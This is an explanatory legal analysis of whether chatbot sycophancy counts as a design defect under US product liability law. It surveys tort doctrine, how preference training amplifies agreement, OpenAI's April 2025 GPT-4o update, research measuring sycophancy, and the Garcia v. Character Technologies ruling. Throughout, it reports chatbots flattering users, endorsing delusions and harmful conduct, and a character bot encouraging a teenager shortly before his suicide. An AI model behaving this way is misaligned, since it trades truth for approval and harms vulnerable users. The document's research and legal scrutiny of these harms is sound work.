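# Sycophancy and Other Trained Behaviours of Chatbots as Design Defects in Product Liability Law

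## Product liability and trained behaviour: the basics

Under product liability law, manufacturers and sellers pay for injuries caused by their defective products. American courts developed much of this law in the twentieth century, in cases about power tools, cars and household goods. In the last few years, plaintiffs have begun to apply it to chatbots. Plaintiffs in a group of twelve suits against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, allege a "sycophantic design", according to the National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). Sycophancy here means a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of truth or the user's own interests. The plaintiffs' theory is that this tendency can be a defect, just as a missing blade guard is a defect in a saw.

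### What an injured person must prove

A tort is an act or omission that causes a harm for which courts give a remedy, usually money. The most familiar tort is negligence, the failure to take reasonable care. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), a plaintiff who alleges negligence must ordinarily prove that the defendant owed her a duty and breached it, that she suffered an injury of a kind the courts recognise, and that the breach caused the injury. To prove causation, she must show that the injury would not have happened but for the breach, and that the breach and the injury are connected directly enough, which typically means that the defendant could reasonably have anticipated that kind of harm.

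The requirement of a recognised injury matters more for chatbots than for saws. Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan points out in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that negligence law imposes a duty to avoid purely emotional or economic harm only in narrow circumstances. If a chatbot leaves a user severely distressed but physically unhurt, the user may therefore have no negligence claim.

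Under strict liability, the plaintiff must show that a commercial seller sold the product, that it was defective at the time of sale, and that the defect caused her injury. She need not prove carelessness. The landmark case is *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products*, which the Supreme Court of California decided in 1963. Greenman was using a power tool as a lathe, one of its advertised uses, when a piece of wood flew out and badly injured his forehead. The lower court had found no negligence by the manufacturer. The supreme court held the manufacturer liable anyway, reasoning that companies that put defective products on the market should bear the cost of the injuries because the people who get hurt cannot protect themselves.

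According to the Congressional Research Service's *Products Liability* (2014), most courts adopted strict liability for nearly all product cases in the 1960s and 1970s, but many have since kept it for manufacturing errors and returned to something like negligence for designs and warnings, often while still calling the standard strict. Plaintiffs commonly plead both negligence and product liability on the same facts. The remaining difference is that the jury examines the company's conduct under negligence and the finished product under product liability.

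### Three kinds of defect

Suppose a company makes table saws with a guard over the blade. One saw leaves the factory with a cracked guard, the guard breaks off, and the owner loses a finger. That saw has a manufacturing defect because it departs from the company's own plan, and the company is liable no matter how careful it was. In a real case, a child was severely burned while playing with a disposable lighter whose safety latch was missing. The court let the claim proceed because a jury might reasonably conclude that this particular lighter was "a lemon".

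If the company designs its saw without a guard, every saw it makes is equally dangerous, and the claim is for a design defect. In *Young v. Pollock Engineering Group* (2005), a worker was loading a machine when a colleague accidentally switched it on and crushed his hand. His employer later fitted a barrier guard around the machine. A federal appeals court held that the worker had enough evidence of a defective design for his case to continue. Some courts judge a design by how safe an ordinary consumer would expect the product to be, and most now weigh its risks against the cost of removing them. A manufacturer that loses a design claim may have to change or withdraw the whole product line, so it has more at stake than in a claim about one defective unit.

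A warning defect is a failure to give adequate notice of a danger or of how to avoid it, as when the saw's manual omits the risk that the blade will throw wood back at the user. Printing the information somewhere may not be enough. In *Carruth v. Pittway* (1994), a family installed a smoke detector in a pocket of "dead air", where smoke does not circulate easily, and died in a fire two days later. The manufacturer had mentioned the problem in a seven-page pamphlet of small, tight print. The Alabama court thought a jury could find that warning inadequate.

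### State law and the Restatements

Most tort law in the United States is state law. Judges made most of it case by case, though many legislatures have since added statutes. Federal courts normally apply state law in product cases, as the appeals court in *Young* did with Minnesota's. The same chatbot could therefore be defective in one state and not in another, on identical evidence.

Lawyers look for common ground in the Restatements. The American Law Institute (2025), a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, writes and publishes them, and describes them as clear formulations of judge-made law as it stands "or might appropriately be stated by a court". A Restatement can therefore propose reforms as well as summarise existing law. It has no legal force of its own. Brooklyn Law School classes the Restatements as commentary in its research guide, but notes that many courts find them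 highly persuasive.

Two Restatements recur in product cases. Section 402A of the Second Restatement, from 1965, spread strict liability across the country. The Third Restatement's volume on product liability, from 1998, replaced that section with separate standards for the three kinds of defect. Courts have widely adopted the three categories, but they have been less willing to require plaintiffs to prove a reasonable alternative design, meaning a feasible safer version of the product. CALI's casebook chapter *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition* gives this apparent requirement as one reason the 1998 text is controversial. Many judges still cite section 402A.

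### The stages of a lawsuit

A civil case begins when the plaintiff files a complaint, which sets out the alleged facts and the legal claims. The defendant often responds with a motion to dismiss, or in California a demurrer, arguing that the alleged facts, even if true, give the plaintiff no legal claim. The judge assumes these facts are true when ruling, and no one has yet had to produce evidence for them.

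*Garcia v. Character Technologies* is the best-known of the chatbot cases. Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play fictional characters, after her fourteen-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida denied part of the defendants' motion to dismiss and let product liability claims go ahead. Rinkerman (2026) stresses in *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts* that such a ruling does not decide whether the allegations are true or whether the claims will succeed. The defendants agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury tested Garcia's account of what the chatbot did.

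If a claim survives, discovery follows, in which each side obtains documents and testimony from the other. This stage may matter most for claims about trained behaviour, because the company holds nearly all the records of how it trained and tested the model. The National Law Review predicts that the plaintiffs suing OpenAI will ask for internal safety evaluations and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into bad behaviour before release. Either side can then seek summary judgment, a ruling without trial because the evidence leaves no real dispute about the facts that matter. At trial the plaintiff must show that her case is more likely true than not, and the loser may appeal.

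The vast majority of federal civil cases end before trial, according to U.S. Courts, the federal judiciary's information service. For those that reach trial, the Congressional Research Service's *Lawsuits Against the Federal Government* gives a median of 33.7 months from filing to trial for the year ending in June 2026.

When many people bring similar suits, a court system can assign them to one judge for the work before trial. The twelve suits against OpenAI have been coordinated this way in a single San Francisco court since February 2026. The claims remain separate, so each plaintiff still has to prove what happened to her. The judge may select a few cases for early trials, called bellwether trials. A bellwether verdict binds only the parties to that case, but both sides use it to estimate what the remaining cases are worth, and settlements often follow.

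### How a chatbot gets its behaviour

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a mathematical function that takes in text and predicts what should come next. Its predictions depend on a vast array of numbers called weights. Programmers write the rules of ordinary software by hand, but an automated process sets a language model's weights in several steps.

In pretraining, developers start with more or less random weights and a huge collection of text, much of it from the internet. The model receives the beginning of a sentence, such as "The cat sat on a", and predicts the next word. An algorithm compares the prediction with the real word and adjusts the weights slightly to make the next prediction closer. After an enormous number of repetitions, the model can continue almost any text but cannot yet do much else.

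Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples. People, and increasingly other models, write instructions and good answers to them, and training on these examples makes the model more likely to give similar answers. Developers use fine-tuning to teach a model to follow instructions, to specialise it, or to stop it from helping with things like weapons.

In preference training, human raters indicate which replies they prefer, and developers train a second model to predict those ratings. They then adjust the chatbot's weights towards replies that the second model scores highly, using that score as the reward signal. Developers can reward a model for correct answers in mathematics and computer code, but in preference training they reward it for replies that people like. This is one way that raters' preference for replies that agree with them can pass into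 the model.

The system prompt comes after training. It is a set of standing instructions, in ordinary language, that the developer supplies to the model along with the user's messages. It does not change the model's weights, so the developer can rewrite it without retraining the model. The same model may run as a consumer chatbot under one system prompt and as a programming assistant under another.

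### What a disposition is

A chatbot can answer the same message differently on two occasions, because the software usually picks each word with some randomness from among the likely ones. Claims about how a model behaves are therefore claims about how often it behaves that way. A model's disposition to behave in a certain way is the average probability that it does so across a stated range of conversations, with common conversations counting for more than rare ones.

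Suppose testers run 1,000 conversations in which the user voices a paranoid delusion, and the model endorses the delusion in 80 of them. Its rate of endorsing delusions in such conversations is about 8 per cent. Across all its conversations, most of which are about things like recipes and homework, the rate might be close to zero. Both figures would be accurate, and opposing lawyers would probably cite different ones.

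If a programmer had typed an instruction to agree with every user, an engineer could find that line of code, see who added it and when, and delete it. A trained disposition has no such location because it comes from a great many weights acting together, and the same weights also produce the model's useful behaviour. Developers learn about a disposition mainly by running the model and counting how often the behaviour appears.

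A disposition is also different from one bad reply. A shocking transcript proves that the model can produce such a reply, but not whether the reply is typical or one in a million. Even a very rare reply differs from the saw with the cracked guard, because every copy of a given version has the same weights and so the same chance of producing that reply in the same conversation. Ramakrishnan concludes for a similar reason that such flaws are probably not manufacturing defects, which courts understand as errors in a particular unit. If a disposition is a defect of the product itself, it is most likely a design defect.

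### The central difficulty

Two facts complicate a design-defect claim against the maker of a chatbot. The maker chose the training process but did not write the behaviour, and the behaviour does its harm through words.

Ramakrishnan accepts that a system prompt is plausibly part of a model's design. If a developer's prompt tells the model to put great weight on pleasing the user, and the model then validates a psychotic user's delusions, a jury can sensibly ask whether the developer should have designed it differently. But he describes pretraining as an automated search in which the weights are "discovered rather than designed". If nothing is wrong with the prompt but the model has a harmful tendency that nobody tested for, he thinks asking jurors about an alternative design risks confusing them. He would have them ask how much testing the company owed the public, which is a negligence question.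 Catherine Sharkey, a leading advocate of product liability for AI, has answered that developers' choices in cleaning data and testing models can also support a product liability claim. Ramakrishnan concedes the point but expects product liability's focus on the finished product to distort how jurors judge those choices.

His argument is more convincing for pretraining than for preference training. A company that trains on preferences decides whose judgements to collect, what to ask the raters and how hard to push the model towards a high score, and it can measure the result before release. These choices look a good deal like design decisions, even if no one involved wanted a sycophantic model.

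Defendants can also object that no one can trace a given reply to a specific piece of programming, a problem that the National Law Review lists among the unsettled questions in the OpenAI litigation. This seems less serious than it sounds, because a chatbot's measured tendency to behave in a certain way is much the same type of evidence as the overall fatality rate of a line of cars. Ramakrishnan notes that courts already look at such rates in negligence cases about car design, along with the manufacturer's policies and release decisions.

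A harder problem is that a chatbot, unlike a saw, injures through words. Its reply injures someone only if a person reads it, believes it or is moved by it, and then acts. A defendant can therefore argue that the plaintiff is really complaining about ideas, which the First Amendment may protect, and that the true cause of the injury was the user's own decision or an illness that began long before the first conversation.

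## How training makes a chatbot agreeable, and what harm has been measured

A plaintiff who calls sycophancy a design defect must connect it to choices the developer made in training, and then to an injury. Researchers have good evidence on how training produces sycophancy. Their evidence on injury is thinner, and nearly all of it concerns harms much milder than those alleged in the lawsuits.

### How a mild preference grows

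Developers call the model that predicts raters' preferences the reward model, and usually train it on comparisons between two replies to the same message. The standard method gives every reply a score, r, and assumes that the chance of a rater preferring reply A to reply B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The Bradley-Terry model calculates the probability that a rater will prefer one answer to another from the difference between the answers' scores. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a wider gap brings it closer to certainty that the rater will prefer the higher-scoring answer. The developer already has the raters' choices, so an algorithm finds the scores that best fit those choices.

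Suppose a user writes that antibiotics will cure her cold. Reply A agrees, while reply B explains that viruses cause colds and antibiotics do nothing to viruses. If 60 of 100 raters prefer A, the scores that fit their choices put A above B by the natural logarithm of 60/40, or about 0.41.

The developer then adjusts the chatbot towards high-scoring replies, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out the result for an idealised case of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common form of preference training. Training multiplies each reply's original probability by e^(βr), then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. Here r is the reply's score, and β measures how hard the developer pushes towards high scores.

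If the chatbot agreed about the antibiotics 30 per cent of the time before this step, it will agree 39 per cent of the time at β = 1, 59 per cent at β = 3 and 76 per cent at β = 5. In each case, raters prefer agreement by only 60 to 40. If they preferred the correction by the same margin, a β of 5 would cut agreement to about 5 per cent. Optimisation can therefore reduce or amplify sycophancy, depending on which reply scores higher.

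Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour the wrong reply. They took factual questions, added either a user's mistaken belief or a challenge to the model's first answer, and had publicly available reward models score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each prompt. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts. When the researchers generated several replies to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one, increasing the number of candidates raised agreement on those prompts and lowered it on the others. A company can fairly point out that agreement fell on most prompts, but a reward signal that favours the user's error in a third of such cases is still a serious flaw in something the company built and could have tested.

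Raters may reward a reply that agrees with a user's mistake because agreement seems kinder, or because they hold the same mistaken belief. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sharing the mistake is most harmful when the person who wrote the message also rates the reply.

### Where the pressure to agree comes from

In a classic 2023 study, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic, the maker of Claude, tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When the researchers replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the assistants often apologised and sometimes switched to a wrong answer. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 per cent of questions. The assistants also gave warmer feedback on an argument when the user said they liked it.

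To look for a cause, the team had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's preference data for 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness. They then fitted a statistical model to predict from these features which reply the rater had chosen. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the best predictors, but the effect was modest. No single feature changed the probability of a reply being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful replies.

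"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" tested the reward model used to train Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. The model scored a persuasive sycophantic reply above a correction with no explanation 95 per cent of the time. It usually preferred a correction that explained the error, but on the hardest misconceptions it preferred the sycophantic reply 45 per cent of the time.

Some forms of sycophancy increased when Claude 2's preference training optimised against this reward model, while using the reward model to select the best of several replies reduced others. Claude 2 was already sycophantic before preference training began, so the earlier stages of training probably contributed. A defendant could use that finding against a plaintiff who blames preference training alone. The plaintiff could reply that, according to Sharma and colleagues, a reward model that strongly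 penalised sycophancy should have removed it during training.

Researchers at Meta have since weakened the explanation that models learn to flatter because raters like flattery. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded how agreeable replies were in three large sets of human preferences. People preferred the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in votes from the public website Chatbot Arena, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset with raters from five countries. Much of this margin came from cases where the user was right and agreement was appropriate.

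The exceptions are more relevant to the lawsuits. When users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one. This suggests that a developer's choice of raters and questions affects how much sycophancy it rewards, although the difference can't be traced to a single cause because the two groups saw different examples and worked under different instructions.

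Developers now also use other models to rate replies against written criteria. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 values that they expected to encourage sycophancy, such as supportiveness and empathy, and had Claude write a grading rubric for each without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They trained a small Llama model on each rubric, and another copy on a rubric for the opposite value. Models trained on the chosen values agreed inappropriately 39.9 per cent of the time on average, against 36.9 per cent for their opposites. The difference is small, but it ran in the same direction in all 20 pairs and was still growing when training stopped. A rubric could also be valuable evidence in court, because jurors can read it for themselves.

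*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) provides related evidence that a company may make its chatbot less truthful by trying to make it kinder.

The largest effect in the Meta study arose after training. Many chatbots store facts about a user and include them with her messages to the model. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before her message, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of seven points across 14 models. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A memory feature is software that engineers wrote on purpose, so a plaintiff could challenge it without arguing that anyone designed the model's weights.

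### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of a company making its chatbot more sycophantic is an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI published two accounts of it within days. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is the fuller account.

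OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the reply, and the weight given to each shapes the finished model. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to the use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The people who press the thumbs buttons also wrote the messages, an arrangement that Shapira and colleagues suspect produces the most bias.

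Before release, OpenAI ran the new model through its standard offline tests, which cover areas such as mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. It then ran an A/B test, which compares two versions of a product on real users, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. None of the release tests measured sycophancy specifically. OpenAI had teams researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not made their work part of the release process.

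Some expert testers told OpenAI that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and several worried about its changed tone and style, although they did not identify sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI released the update despite these concerns because trial users had responded well, and later called the decision "the wrong call".

OpenAI began releasing its update to GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, it could see that the model was behaving badly. The company said the model was flattering users, validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. Late that night, engineers changed the system prompt, which reduced much of the problem without retraining. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behaviour and personality problems as grounds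 for blocking a launch.

OpenAI has given plaintiffs a very clear record of its design choices. It identified the signal it had added, described the warning it had received and explained why it went ahead. It also acknowledged that staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", and that its Model Spec, the public document setting out how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy.

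OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and wrote only that the changes "may have played a part". It published no figures for sycophancy before and after the update, so outsiders cannot tell how large the change was. The faulty version was in general use for only about four days, so it cannot by itself explain an injury that developed over months of conversation. The restored version may also have been sycophantic, but to a lesser degree.

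### How researchers measure sycophancy

One common test uses questions with known answers. A researcher either challenges a model's correct answer, as Sharma and colleagues did, or adds a mistaken belief to the question. Ibrahim and colleagues ask each question with and without a line such as "I think the answer is X", where X is wrong. If a model gets both versions wrong, the error may only reflect ignorance, so the team subtracts one error rate from the other to isolate the answers that changed because of the user's belief. Batista and Griffiths (2026) report in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* that Fanous and colleagues tested models on medical and mathematical questions and found that they switched from a correct to an incorrect answer in 14.7 per cent of cases.

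Requests for personal advice have no agreed correct answer, so researchers compare models' responses with people's judgments. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's community had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every post selected, but the models affirmed the writer's actions in 51 per cent of cases on average. On a second set of 6,560 statements about harmful conduct, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the models endorsed the conduct 47 per cent of the time.

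*When the market asks no price* reports that in a benchmark called ELEPHANT, models presented with each side of a moral conflict in turn affirmed both sides in 48 per cent of cases. The two parties cannot both be wholly right, so the harshness of Reddit users' judgements does not explain this result.

The conversations in the lawsuits went on much longer than one question and one answer. In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány and colleagues simulated longer conversations between a chatbot and a language model playing a user who wondered whether his coworkers had deliberately not invited him to lunch. Another model rated each message for paranoia from 1 to 10, and the ratings rose as the conversation continued. But the researchers had built confirmation bias into the simulated user, so the experiment shows how a chatbot and a suspicious person could reinforce each other's statements, but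 not how often real people respond that way.

Scores for more recent models vary widely. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote 3,298 messages designed to draw out unwarranted agreement and sent them to 14 models, including Claude 4.6 Opus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Without any user profile, the rate of inappropriate agreement ran from 0.18 per cent for the best model to 47.88 per cent for the worst, with several Claude models near the low end. The test was deliberately difficult, so these rates are a poor guide to ordinary use. Even so, the differences between models make it hard to argue that rates at the high end are unavoidable in a chatbot.

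The messages in the same test varied in how open the user seemed to disagreement. The models agreed inappropriately with 14.0 per cent of the most open messages and 34.2 per cent of the least open. This matters for vulnerable users, because many people with a fixed delusion would seem unwilling to hear a correction.

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) sent 60 standard requests for advice to 102 models from 17 companies and found no upward trend in sycophancy over time.

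### Experiments on people

Cheng and colleagues also ran the most direct experiments on how sycophantic advice affects people's judgement, with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two experiments, people imagined themselves in one of four disputes and read a reply that either affirmed or criticised their conduct. In the third, people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers set the chatbot either to affirm the user's actions or not to, and the affirming version did so about as often as leading commercial models. Participants then rated, on seven-point scales, how far they were in the right and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

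| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, varying the reply's tone | 804 | +2.04 points (62%) | −1.45 points (28%) |
| Imagined dispute, varying its stated source | 801 | +1.53 points (43%) | −1.03 points (21%) |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 points (25%) | −0.49 points (10%) |

The figures compare people who received sycophantic replies with those who received critical ones. The effects were smallest in the live chat, the most realistic of the three. Whether the reply sounded warm or mechanical made no significant difference, nor did whether participants believed that a person or an AI had written it. In letters to the other party, 75 per cent of people who received critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who received sycophantic ones. Participants nonetheless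 rated the sycophantic replies as better and were about 13 per cent more likely to say they would return for similar advice, so a company that optimises for satisfaction may not notice the harm.

These experiments have limits that a defendant would raise. They compared affirmation only with disapproval, not with a neutral reply or no advice, so some of the difference may come from criticism making people more contrite. The main outcomes were intentions, which participants reported immediately. Cheng, Lee and colleagues explain in a 2025 preprint, an earlier version of the work, that they chose fairly low-stakes conflicts to avoid distressing anyone.

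Batista and Griffiths explain how agreement could mislead even a careful person. Suppose someone tells a chatbot her theory, and the chatbot responds with examples chosen to fit it. If she takes those examples for independent evidence, then by ordinary probability theory she should become more confident each time, although she has learned nothing about whether the theory is true. She only has to misjudge how the chatbot selects its examples for this to happen, even if she isn't gullible and doesn't want to be right.

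In one experiment, 557 people saw the sequence 2-4-6 and had to guess the hidden rule, which was that all three numbers are even. A chatbot then gave them further sequences over three rounds. Of those who saw random even numbers, 29.5 per cent found the rule. Only 5.9 per cent did with default GPT-5.1, and confidence in that group rose about as much as it did with a chatbot told to be sycophantic. The choice of examples probably mattered more than flattery, because 11.8 per cent found the rule with a version instructed to praise them enthusiastically. These results come from a number puzzle and may not apply to delusions.

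Political opinions appear harder to change. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people, in which sycophantic chatbots made participants' views more extreme and more certain. Conlon and Schwardmann point out, however, that standard models had no effect on attitudes, and that the changes came from models explicitly instructed to agree or disagree.

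Conlon and Schwardmann's own experiment is the strongest evidence for the defence. They gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then discussed the decision with a chatbot, and a control group did not. The chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63 per cent more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet among those who used it, people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than in the control group. Of 249 researchers who made predictions beforehand, 82 per cent expected the chatbot to move them further apart. Conlon and Schwardmann think users got useful information from the chatbot and discounted its flattery.

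This result is less at odds with Cheng and colleagues' than it seems, because Conlon and Schwardmann compared a sycophantic chatbot with no chatbot, while Cheng and colleagues compared it with a critical one. A design-defect claim depends on comparing two versions of a product, which Conlon and Schwardmann also did. When they instructed the chatbot to be more sycophantic, it moved people away from their initial leaning less, but still left them no closer to that leaning than people who had no chatbot. Both studies thus suggest that a less agreeable version would have left users less attached to their first view. Their findings differ on what users want. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants enjoyed the extra-sycophantic version less and found it less useful, perhaps because ordinary models already flatter people about as much as people like.

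### Delusions and severe injury

None of these experiments measured delusions, self-harm or suicide, and no ethics committee would let researchers try to induce them. The evidence on these harms comes from patients' histories, chat logs and court documents.

Case reports are the weakest of these for proving cause. A psychiatrist may describe a patient who talked to a chatbot for weeks and became convinced he had a special mission, and the transcript may show the chatbot encouraging him. Such a report is enough to establish that this sequence of events can occur, but not how often it does or whether the patient would have fallen ill anyway. The illness itself may cause someone entering a psychotic episode to sleep less, withdraw from friends and spend whole nights talking to a chatbot. Court filings have the further problem that they contain mostly unproven allegations.

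*Characterizing the spiral*, a 2026 review of possible mechanisms, reports that in chat logs studied by Moore and colleagues, users tended to continue longer when a chatbot endorsed their delusions, attributed grand significance to them or misrepresented its own abilities. Endorsement may keep people talking, but the correlation could also arise because people with stronger delusions talk longer and provoke more endorsement.

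The review also notes that writers on AI-associated delusions use "sycophancy" for several different things, including validating a belief, elaborating on it, gushing and mirroring the user's emotions. A plaintiff will need to be more precise about which behaviour harmed him. If the chatbot supplied new details for his conspiracy theory, a test of whether it gives in when someone disputes a trivia answer may be weak evidence of that behaviour.

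Studies of this size could not detect a rare harm, so the lack of experimental proof does not show that the risk is negligible. Suppose sycophancy triggered a severe delusional episode in one user in 100,000. The expected number of cases would be about 0.02 among the 2,405 people in all of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, but 5,000 among the 500 million people who, by OpenAI's count, were using ChatGPT each week in April 2025. Finding an effect that rare would require health records for a very large population, linked to what people's chatbots had told them, and the companies hold most of those conversations.

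## Whether a chatbot is a product or protected speech

A product liability claim fails if what caused the harm is not a product, even when the evidence of harm is good. A chatbot company can argue that it runs a service, or that its chatbot produces words, which American courts have long refused to treat as products. If either argument succeeds, the plaintiff loses the strict liability claim but can still sue for negligence. The company could also defeat both claims under the First Amendment, which protects free speech, or Section 230, a federal statute that shields websites from liability for what other people post on them.

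### What counts as a product

Section 402A of the Second Restatement, which Florida and many other states follow, gives examples of products, such as a car, a water heater and a chair, but does not define the term. Section 19 of the Third Restatement defines a product as "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption". Other things, such as electricity, are products when their distribution and use are "sufficiently analogous" to those of tangible goods. Services are not products, even when a company sells them.

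A chatbot is intangible, so a plaintiff who relies on section 19 has to argue by analogy to tangible products. Like a carmaker, the company builds one model and supplies the same version to millions of people who cannot inspect or repair it. A defendant will stress that the model stays on the company's own computers, that many users pay nothing, and that the company can replace it overnight. OpenAI called ChatGPT a "software based service" in its San Francisco filings. A commentator in the National Law Review thinks this description would be decisive if a court accepted it, but such a ruling would decide only the product claims.

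Courts also ask whether strict liability would serve its purpose in a new setting. The Supreme Court of Florida did so when it extended strict liability to injured bystanders in 1976 and, in 1994, to companies that lease out defective goods. This approach helps a chatbot plaintiff because, as in *Greenman*, the people who get hurt cannot protect themselves. A user has no practical way to detect a tendency in a model's weights.

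### Mushrooms, video games and a taxi app

The main obstacle is a line of cases about books and entertainment. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which wild mushrooms to eat, and became so ill that both needed liver transplants. They sued the American publisher, which had neither written nor edited the book. A federal appeals court held that the paper and binding were a product but the information in the book was not. It worried that strict liability would deter authors and publishers from sharing ideas.

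The *Winter* court had to explain why other courts had held the makers of faulty aeronautical charts strictly liable. It compared a chart to a compass, an instrument that the pilot uses, and the encyclopedia to a book about how to use a compass. It also suggested in passing that software might be a product if it failed to do what its makers designed it to do.

A chatbot resembles both speech and a product. Someone who asks it whether a mushroom is safe is consulting it much as the plaintiffs consulted their encyclopedia. But the chatbot is also a machine that calculates an output from an input, and a plaintiff could compare a sycophantic one to a compass that points wherever its user already believes north to be.

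In *James v. Meow Media* (2002), the families of three students murdered in a Kentucky school shooting sued the companies behind video games, a film and websites that the fourteen-year-old killer had used. The appeals court said that the cassettes and other containers could be products but the ideas in them could not. It also thought the boy's reaction was too unusual for the companies to have foreseen. Other courts reached similar results in cases over *Dungeons & Dragons* and a video game that had allegedly inspired a stabbing.

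The makers of a film do not know who is watching it, whereas a chatbot receives everything the user types and writes its reply for that user alone. A company that monitors conversations may therefore have far more notice that a particular user is in danger. This weakens the comparison with *James* on foreseeability, but it does less to answer the objection that ideas are not products.

Plaintiffs have had more success against apps. In *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022), a Lyft driver hit the plaintiff, who alleged that the design of the ride-hailing app had distracted the driver. A Florida trial court held that the app was a product because the claim arose from a defect in the app and not from any idea it expressed. In 2024 a federal magistrate judge recommended the same conclusion about the dating app Grindr. The plaintiff in that case complained that Grindr had no age detection and showed users who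 was nearest to them.

Neither decision carries much authority. *Brookes* comes from a single trial court, and the Grindr case ended before the district judge adopted the recommendation. Their facts are also easier than those of a sycophancy case, because a distracting screen can cause a crash whatever words appear on it, while a sycophantic chatbot harms people through what it tells them. Courts have also split over social media platforms, with some judges asking whether the whole platform is a product and others examining its features one at a time.

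### The ruling in Garcia

Whether a chatbot is a product was one of the main issues in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Judge Anne Conway took her facts from the complaint. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas had helped develop LaMDA, a conversational model, at Google. In 2021 Google refused to release it to the public, citing its safety and fairness policies, and some employees worried that people would "ascribe too much meaning" to its text. The two men left and founded Character Technologies, which launched Character.AI about a year later.

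The app was rated for ages twelve and over until August 2024. Its characters typed "Uhm" and "Heh", showed an ellipsis as if they were composing a message, and often insisted that they were real people. Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer, started using it in April 2023 and talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*. He became withdrawn, left his school basketball team and wrote in a journal that he could not go a day without one of the characters. A therapist who knew nothing about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder.

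In February 2024 Sewell's parents confiscated his phone. He found it five days later and asked the character what it would think if he could "come home right now". The character encouraged him, and he killed himself moments later.

The defendants argued that Character.AI was a service. Conway noted that some allegations in the complaint were about content and others were about design choices, and gave examples of each. The right-hand column of the table below adds what the company would have to change to address each allegation.

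| Allegation | Conway's classification | What a remedy would change |
|---|---|---|
| The app does not confirm users' ages | Design | Who can use the app |
| It has no reporting mechanism | Design | The controls on the screen |
| Users cannot exclude indecent content | Design | Which replies reach a user |
| Characters have human mannerisms | Design | The wording of replies |
| Characters had sexual conversations with Sewell | Content | The subject of replies |
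| Characters made remarks about suicide | Content | What replies tell the user |

She held that Character.AI was a product "so far as Plaintiff's claims arise from defects in the Character A.I. app", but not where they arose from the ideas the app expressed. She reasoned that the harmful conversations had been possible only because of the alleged design defects.

This last step is the weakest part of the ruling. An age check might well have kept Sewell off the app, so the missing check is a plausible cause of every conversation he had. But any conversation with a chatbot is possible only because somebody designed the chatbot. If that link were enough to support a design claim, a plaintiff could recast any complaint about content as one about design.

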